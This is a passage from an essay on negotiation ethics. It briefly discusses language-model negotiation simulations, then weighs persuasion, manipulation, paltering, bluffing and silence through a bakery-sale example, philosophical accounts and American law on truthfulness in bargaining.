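The simulations are good evidence that an accurate picture of the counterpart does not guarantee anyone a better result, because an agent that has one can still do worse than before. They don't measure how often this happens to people, who may fail for different reasons than language models do. Hua and colleagues attribute the models' weakness partly to training that rewards them for being open and agreeable. People can take advantage of what they know without special training, as O'Connor and Carnevale's negotiators did when they exploited shared interests.

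Similar mistakes in people and language models are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the models learned from human writing. A model that fixes on the first price may be reproducing a human habit. The agents in Colored Trails do not have this problem, but unlike people, they never miscalculate or take offence.

The best evidence that results between software agents carry over to people is for satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the competition's agents, and people's satisfaction ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those the other agents gave. This does not show whether people also gave the higher-rated agents better terms.

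## When adapting to someone's beliefs becomes manipulation or deception

Knowing what a counterpart believes makes it easier both to persuade them honestly and to mislead them. Several tactics fall between giving a counterpart a reason they care about and lying to them, and people disagree about which of these tactics are wrong.

Suppose Ruth is selling a bakery to Daniel, who believes that organic bread is healthier than ordinary bread. Ruth thinks this is nonsense, but her bakery is certified organic because some customers pay extra for organic bread. A hotel buys about a third of what she bakes, but its manager told her last week that the orders would stop in June. Daniel does not know this. The table shows six things Ruth might do.

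| What Ruth does | How she does it |
|---|---|
| Stresses true reasons that matter to Daniel | "The bakery already has its organic certificate." |
| Argues openly from a belief she does not share | "I don't think organic bread is any healthier. But you do, and converting another bakery would take you a year." |
| Implies that she shares the belief | "People like us care what goes into bread." |
| Leaves a false belief uncorrected | Daniel remarks that the hotel's orders will cover the rent, and Ruth says nothing. |
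| Palters | "The hotel has bought from us every week for nine years." |
| Lies | "The hotel has just signed for another year." |

### Choosing what to stress

Ruth could have talked about the ovens or the parking, but she mentions the certificate because Daniel cares about it. What she says is true and relevant, he knows she wants to sell, and he can ask about anything she leaves out.

The choice of facts can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this concern even about plain information, since nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. One defence is that nobody can present facts without putting some first. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but this does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him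 late for a job interview.

Ruth's better defence is that the certificate is a real reason to buy, given what Daniel wants, and that stressing it does not hide a reason against buying. If the certificate were about to expire, she would lose this defence even though she had said nothing false.

### Arguing from a belief one does not share

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described arguing by pressing people "with consequences drawn from" their own principles or concessions. He called this *ad hominem*, a term that now usually means attacking the speaker. Locke thought such arguments prove little, because showing that someone is wrong does not make their opponent right.

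This limit matters less in a sale than in a debate about nutrition. Ruth only has to show that someone with Daniel's aims should prefer her bakery to one he would have to convert. She does not have to prove that organic bread is healthier. But if Daniel is wrong to believe that it is, even a logical argument may lead him to a purchase he will regret.

In 1997, the political philosopher John Rawls set out conditions for arguing this way with citizens who believe that their religion or philosophy conflicts with democratic principles. Others can "reason from conjecture", starting from what they think these citizens believe and trying to show that the citizens can accept the principles on their own grounds. Rawls required the speaker to be sincere, to explain the purpose openly and to say that the premises are not the speaker's own. Ruth meets the last condition when she tells Daniel that she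 doubts the benefits of organic bread.

Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, defends the practice against three objections: that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to reason within someone else's view. Rawls's conditions largely answer the first, because an open speaker gives no false impression of their own beliefs. The other two objections also apply to a sale. Ruth may have a crude idea of what organic bakers care about, and Daniel may resent a sceptic explaining his convictions to him. By stating his premise aloud, she at least lets him correct it.

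Rawls's speaker wants to clear up a misunderstanding, whereas Ruth wants Daniel's money, so the defence does not automatically apply to her. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for ideal persuasion in a democracy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, they prohibit appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept, which would rule out Ruth's argument. In ordinary trade such a rule would be too strict, because it would stop a greengrocer who dislikes apples from recommending them to someone who loves them.

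The rule is more plausible when the reason depends on a factual belief, because a factual belief, unlike a taste for apples, can be wrong. If Ruth thinks Daniel's theory about bread is mistaken and expects it to lose him his savings, her argument is honest, but it still helps him act on that theory. Her main defence is that she has told him she disagrees, so he can ask her why.

### Implying that one shares it

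When Ruth says "People like us care what goes into bread", she gives a false impression of herself rather than of the bakery. Daniel may now think that an experienced baker agrees with him about organic bread, and may trust her more on other subjects, such as the accounts. Both conclusions are reasonable given what he has heard, but Ruth has faked the evidence.

According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relations and often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen counts many ways of easing social awkwardness as manipulation and denies that manipulation is typically bad. These arguments might excuse Ruth for nodding politely while Daniel talks about flour, but they are less convincing when she pretends to agree with him to get a higher price.

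### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. If this means that the target does not reason at all, as in popular ideas of subliminal advertising, the account excludes Ruth's remark, which works only if Daniel draws a conclusion from it. Including every influence that is not rational would make the account too broad. Dressing well for an interview would then be manipulative, because one smart outfit is weak evidence of how someone usually behaves.

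Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. This describes Ruth's remark well, since she relies on Daniel's sensible habit of trusting people who share his concerns. But the account is hard to apply without first deciding which reasons count, for example the reasons Daniel has based on what he believes now, or those he would have if he knew all the facts.

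Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes it to protect the relationship. This account fits nagging and emotional blackmail but not "people like us", which puts no pressure on Daniel. Most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

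Ordinary bargaining also involves plenty of legitimate pressure. If Ruth truthfully says another buyer is coming on Friday, she puts pressure on Daniel not to delay, but she does not manipulate him. Joel Rudinow's account handles this case better, because he counts pressure as manipulative only if it is aimed at a weakness that the person applying it thinks will make the target unable to resist. Ruth would meet this condition if she knew Daniel could not bear to disappoint people and tearfully told him she was counting on him.

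Robert Noggle proposed a third account in 1996, arguing that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something unimportant. The ideals are those the manipulator accepts, so a seller who sincerely believes in organic bread and persuades Daniel of its benefits is not manipulating him, even if the belief is false. Other philosophers say manipulation depends on whether the resulting belief or reason is actually faulty.

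Noggle's version suits negotiation because its test is what a person is trying to do. By that test, Ruth's open argument differs from her pretence because only the pretence is an attempt to give Daniel a belief she knows is false. The case is less clear if she argues openly but also tries to make him more enthusiastic about organic bread than she thinks he should be, because strengthening an existing error comes close to creating one.

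Charm, nagging and peer pressure are difficult for this account because they do not seem to require any faulty belief or emotion. In 2025 Noggle argued that manipulative pressure leads people into a different kind of mistake, choosing against their own better judgement. A parent who knows that a child should not have a phone but gives in to nagging has made this mistake. Critics doubt that manipulative pressure always works this way, and that the badness of a mistake explains why manipulated people often feel violated. Noggle himself wrote the encyclopedia article that reports these objections.

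### Is openness a good test?

A simpler test is whether Ruth could tell Daniel what she was doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person affected is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Ruth's open argument passes this test, but her pretence fails because it would stop working if she said, "I am pretending to agree with you so that you will trust me."

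Some manipulative behaviour also passes the test. A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and people usually notice when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. In a negotiation, Ruth's tearful appeal to a buyer who hates disappointing people would be just as obvious.

Openness is also too strict a requirement for bargaining. Ruth's asking price may work only because Daniel does not know the least she would accept, but few people would say she has to tell him. A recruiter who offers a candidate two packages to find out which issue matters more to them does not have to explain the purpose either. Secrecy is therefore a reason to look more closely at a tactic, but the judgment depends on whether the negotiator is withholding a private limit or hiding how they are producing a false belief.

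### Silence, misleading truths and lies

Daniel is mistaken when he says that the hotel's orders will cover the rent, but Ruth did not cause his mistake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone in her position must correct it. In *On Duties*, written in 44 BC, Cicero imagines a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more grain ships are on the way. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon argued that a seller must not deceive anyone but does not have to reveal everything that buyers would like to know. His pupil Antipater thought that the merchant should tell them, and Cicero agreed.

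The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in 1978 that people who spend money and effort finding something out should often be free to keep it to themselves and profit from it, since otherwise they would have little reason to look. This might justify silence from a buyer who has paid for a geological survey, but not from Ruth, who learned about the hotel simply because she owned the bakery.

Paltering goes further than silence, because Ruth says something to maintain Daniel's false belief. The philosopher Jonathan Adler has defended the common view that misleading someone with the truth is usually less bad than lying, partly because the listener draws the false conclusion. Jennifer Saul has argued that there is no general moral difference between the two. The responses of people deceived in Rogers and colleagues' experiments mostly fit Saul's view, since paltering reduced their willingness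 to negotiate again as much as lying did.

When Ruth lies, she gives Daniel her word on the exact point he cares about. A careful listener could notice that she mentioned nine years of past orders but not next year's, but could not tell that the new contract does not exist. The extra wrong in lying is clearest when the listener could reasonably have seen through a palter. If Daniel has never bought a business and does not know what to ask, paltering is almost as wrong as lying.

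### Is bluffing part of the game?

Lies about one's own limits may be a special case. Suppose Ruth would accept $80,000 but says her minimum is $90,000. The best-known defence of such bluffs is Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). Carr compared most business bluffing to bluffing in poker, calling it "game strategy" that does not reflect badly on the bluffer's morals.

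Carr compared bluffing in business to bluffing in poker. He claimed that it is normal, that most business people accept it, and that those who refuse to do it put themselves at a serious disadvantage. Even if all of this is true, bluffing could still be wrong, because people can get used to an unfair practice. Poker players also choose to play and know the rules, but a first-time buyer may not know that the seller treats the negotiation as a game, and someone who needs a job or a home cannot easily refuse to take part. The comparison is most convincing when both sides are experienced dealers.

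The philosopher Thomas Carson offered a different defence in 1993. He argued that a statement is a lie only if the speaker gives some assurance that it is true. Negotiators normally expect each other to misstate their limits, so they give no such assurance, and a bluff is typically not a lie. Carson thought that negotiators may usually misstate their position if they have good reason to believe that the counterpart is doing the same, but usually not otherwise. Ruth could therefore bluff against a professional buyer but not against a novice who had just told her honestly what he could afford.

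One difficulty with Carson's defence is that a bluff has to be at least partly believable to be worth making. If Daniel gave no weight to Ruth's claim about $90,000, she would gain nothing by making it.

Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, also defends these bluffs but rejects the argument that negotiators consent to them. He argues that negotiators in a fair setting knowingly assume the risk of hearing a bluff. Similarly, spectators who sit near the field at a baseball game accept the risk of being hit by a ball without agreeing to be hit. The comparison suggests a weakness in this defence, because a bluffer intends to mislead the counterpart, whereas a batter isn't aiming at the spectators.

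Strudler also argues that such bluffs work as signals that help the parties reach agreement. If Ruth says firmly that $90,000 is her limit, Daniel may learn that offering $60,000 is a waste of time, even if he does not take the number literally. But Ruth could send much the same signal honestly by saying that $60,000 is far too low.

Sherwood (2021), in *A lie is a lie*, argues that lying in business, including in negotiation, is as wrong as lying elsewhere unless weightier moral considerations justify it. He adds that it is usually unnecessary and bad for the negotiator. He rejects defences based on consent, self-defence, the greater good, practicality, and the duty to serve a client or employer. In *An Unreasonable Assumption*, a reply to Strudler, Sherwood (2025) also disputes the arguments about risk and signalling.

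On an intermediate view, the duty to be honest depends on trust. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, argue that the duty weakens when people have no grounds to trust others to follow the same rules. In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, a later reply to Strudler, they add that a justified deception can still be regrettable, meaning the world would be better with less of it. They therefore want negotiators to look for fair and practical ways to reduce deception.

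Bargaining theory partly supports the claim that bluffing is regrettable. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, buyers and sellers who shade their prices miss some worthwhile deals. But those traders only name prices and say nothing false about their limits, so perfectly truthful speech would not recover those deals.

### Betting against a forecast known to be wrong

In the contingent contract described earlier, the seller thought the business had an 80 per cent chance of meeting a sales target, and the buyer thought it had a 30 per cent chance. The buyer paid $42,000 at once and promised another $50,000 if the business met the target. Now suppose the buyer has privately learned that the business will certainly miss the target. He will get it for $42,000, although the seller expects $82,000.

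Both sides want this contract, and economists normally treat such agreement as a sign that a deal benefits everyone. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement should not count if people agree for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope the bridge will end the old way of life, while others want the convenience and are sure the old way of life will survive. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that an international organization should not treat it as a reason to fund the bridge.

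Mongin is writing about what an outside observer should conclude from an agreement. The buyer and seller may still be entitled to make their contract even if their agreement does not prove that it benefits both. The argument matters more to a mediator, who cannot recommend a contingent contract just because both sides like it.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a less sweeping test. They compare a swap of fruit between Alice, who prefers apples, and Bob, who prefers bananas, with a bet between Ann and Bill. Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third, so each expects to end up with $1.33, but no single estimate would let both expect a profit. Under their test, a deal counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it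 given their actual beliefs, and would still prefer it under at least one belief that they could all share.

Whether the contingent contract passes depends on why the seller wanted at least 80 and the buyer would pay no more than 60. Suppose the business is worth 80 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, whether or not it meets the target. The seller then gains only if the chance of meeting the target is above 76 per cent, and the buyer only if it is below 36 per cent. They can't both expect to gain unless they disagree about that chance, so the contract is a pure bet. It also moves the business to the person who values it less. If the buyer knows the target is out of reach, he gains 18 and the seller loses 38.

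More plausibly, the business is worth more to both sides if it meets the target. The values below give the same 80 and 60 when combined with each side's forecast.

| | Worth to the seller | Total payment | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| Target missed | 40 | 42 | 45 |

The seller now gains 2 and the buyer gains 3 whatever happens, so the contract passes under any shared forecast. The buyer's secret also harms the seller much less. If she had known the truth, she could have asked for up to 45 instead of 42, but she is still better off than if she had kept the business.

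The test cannot detect dishonesty, however, because it leaves out what each party knows. In another of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Agnes asks Barry to invest $1 million in a start-up in return for half the profit. Success would bring in $10 million. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent, and he puts it at 30. The deal passes because any shared estimate above one in six would justify it for both. It would still pass if Agnes secretly knew her product did not work, although she would then be cheating Barry.

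The test can also pass a deal because of an outcome that nobody expects. Gilboa and colleagues describe two investors who are each certain of a different result. Their joint project passes only because both would do well in a third case, which both consider impossible. The researchers are cautious about basing policy on their test. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that it may be too narrow for people who do not have definite probabilities in mind.

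A deal that fails the test is not necessarily unfair. Two friends who bet on an election both know that they disagree, and each accepts the risk of being wrong. A buyer who proposes a contingent contract also reveals that he doubts the seller's forecast, so she can ask him why. If he has studied the same accounts and reached a gloomier conclusion, she has had fair warning. If he knows that the target is out of reach, she still has that warning, but he appears to be taking a risk when he is not. The unfairness comes from the fact he conceals, so whether he may keep quiet depends on the same considerations as Ruth's silence about the hotel, including how he learned the fact and whether the seller could have discovered it.

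### What American law allows

The rules for lawyers are more permissive than many of these moral views. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, bars a lawyer acting for a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to another person. But under an official comment to the rule, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact (Practising Law Institute, *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*).

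The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) reports that the Association's ethics committee also puts statements about negotiating goals and willingness to compromise in this category. The committee contrasts them with an employer's lawyer telling a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee while knowing it will cost $20. Ruth's lawyer could therefore probably overstate her lowest price but could not invent a hotel contract. A recruiter's lawyer could probably also pretend to prefer New York to "concede" San Francisco, though most people would call that a lie.

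Lawyers disagree about how far this freedom extends. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" and argues that two of the committee's opinions treat a client's actual bottom line as a material fact. On that reading, a lawyer can safely say "we want $90,000" but perhaps not "my client has told me not to accept less than $90,000."

The Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) state that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side. But they must disclose facts when that is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure. *Office of the General Counsel*, a column on legal ethics, adds that a lawyer may not settle a case without revealing that the client has died. The comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements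 to Others* also covers partly true but misleading statements, so a lawyer who paltered about the hotel could face discipline.

Rule 4.1 does not apply to buyers and sellers who speak for themselves. The classic case on their silence is *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). In February 1815 Hector Organ, a merchant in New Orleans, learned before most people that the United States and Britain had made peace. He agreed to buy a large quantity of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm, which did not know that the blockade would soon end. One of the sellers asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ apparently did not answer. The price then rose by 30 to 50 per cent.

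Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ had no duty to share news equally accessible to both sides, but that neither side could say or do anything to deceive the other. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had deceived the other side. The Court did not decide that a buyer may ignore a direct question, though people often cite the case as permission to stay silent.

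Modern law gives less protection to silence. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, treats a half-truth as a misrepresentation, so Ruth's palter could allow Daniel to cancel the purchase. Silence can have the same effect if she knows that speaking up would correct his mistake about a basic assumption of the deal, and if staying quiet falls short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. Staying quiet about the loss of a third of the bakery's sales might well meet this test, though courts differ in how they apply it. A buyer does not ordinarily have to tell a seller that the property is worth more than the seller thinks.

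Someone who behaves badly may therefore face no legal consequences. Daniel would probably have no remedy if Ruth pretended to share his views on organic bread or wore him down by nagging. But he might be able to cancel the purchase if she told him in good faith that the hotel had signed for another year, when her bookkeeper had misinformed her. Under the *Restatement*, an honest misstatement can be enough if it is important and he was justified in relying on it. A lawyer who repeated the same mistake would not have broken Rule 4.1, which applies only to statements the lawyer knows to be false, as The Law for Lawyers Today notes.
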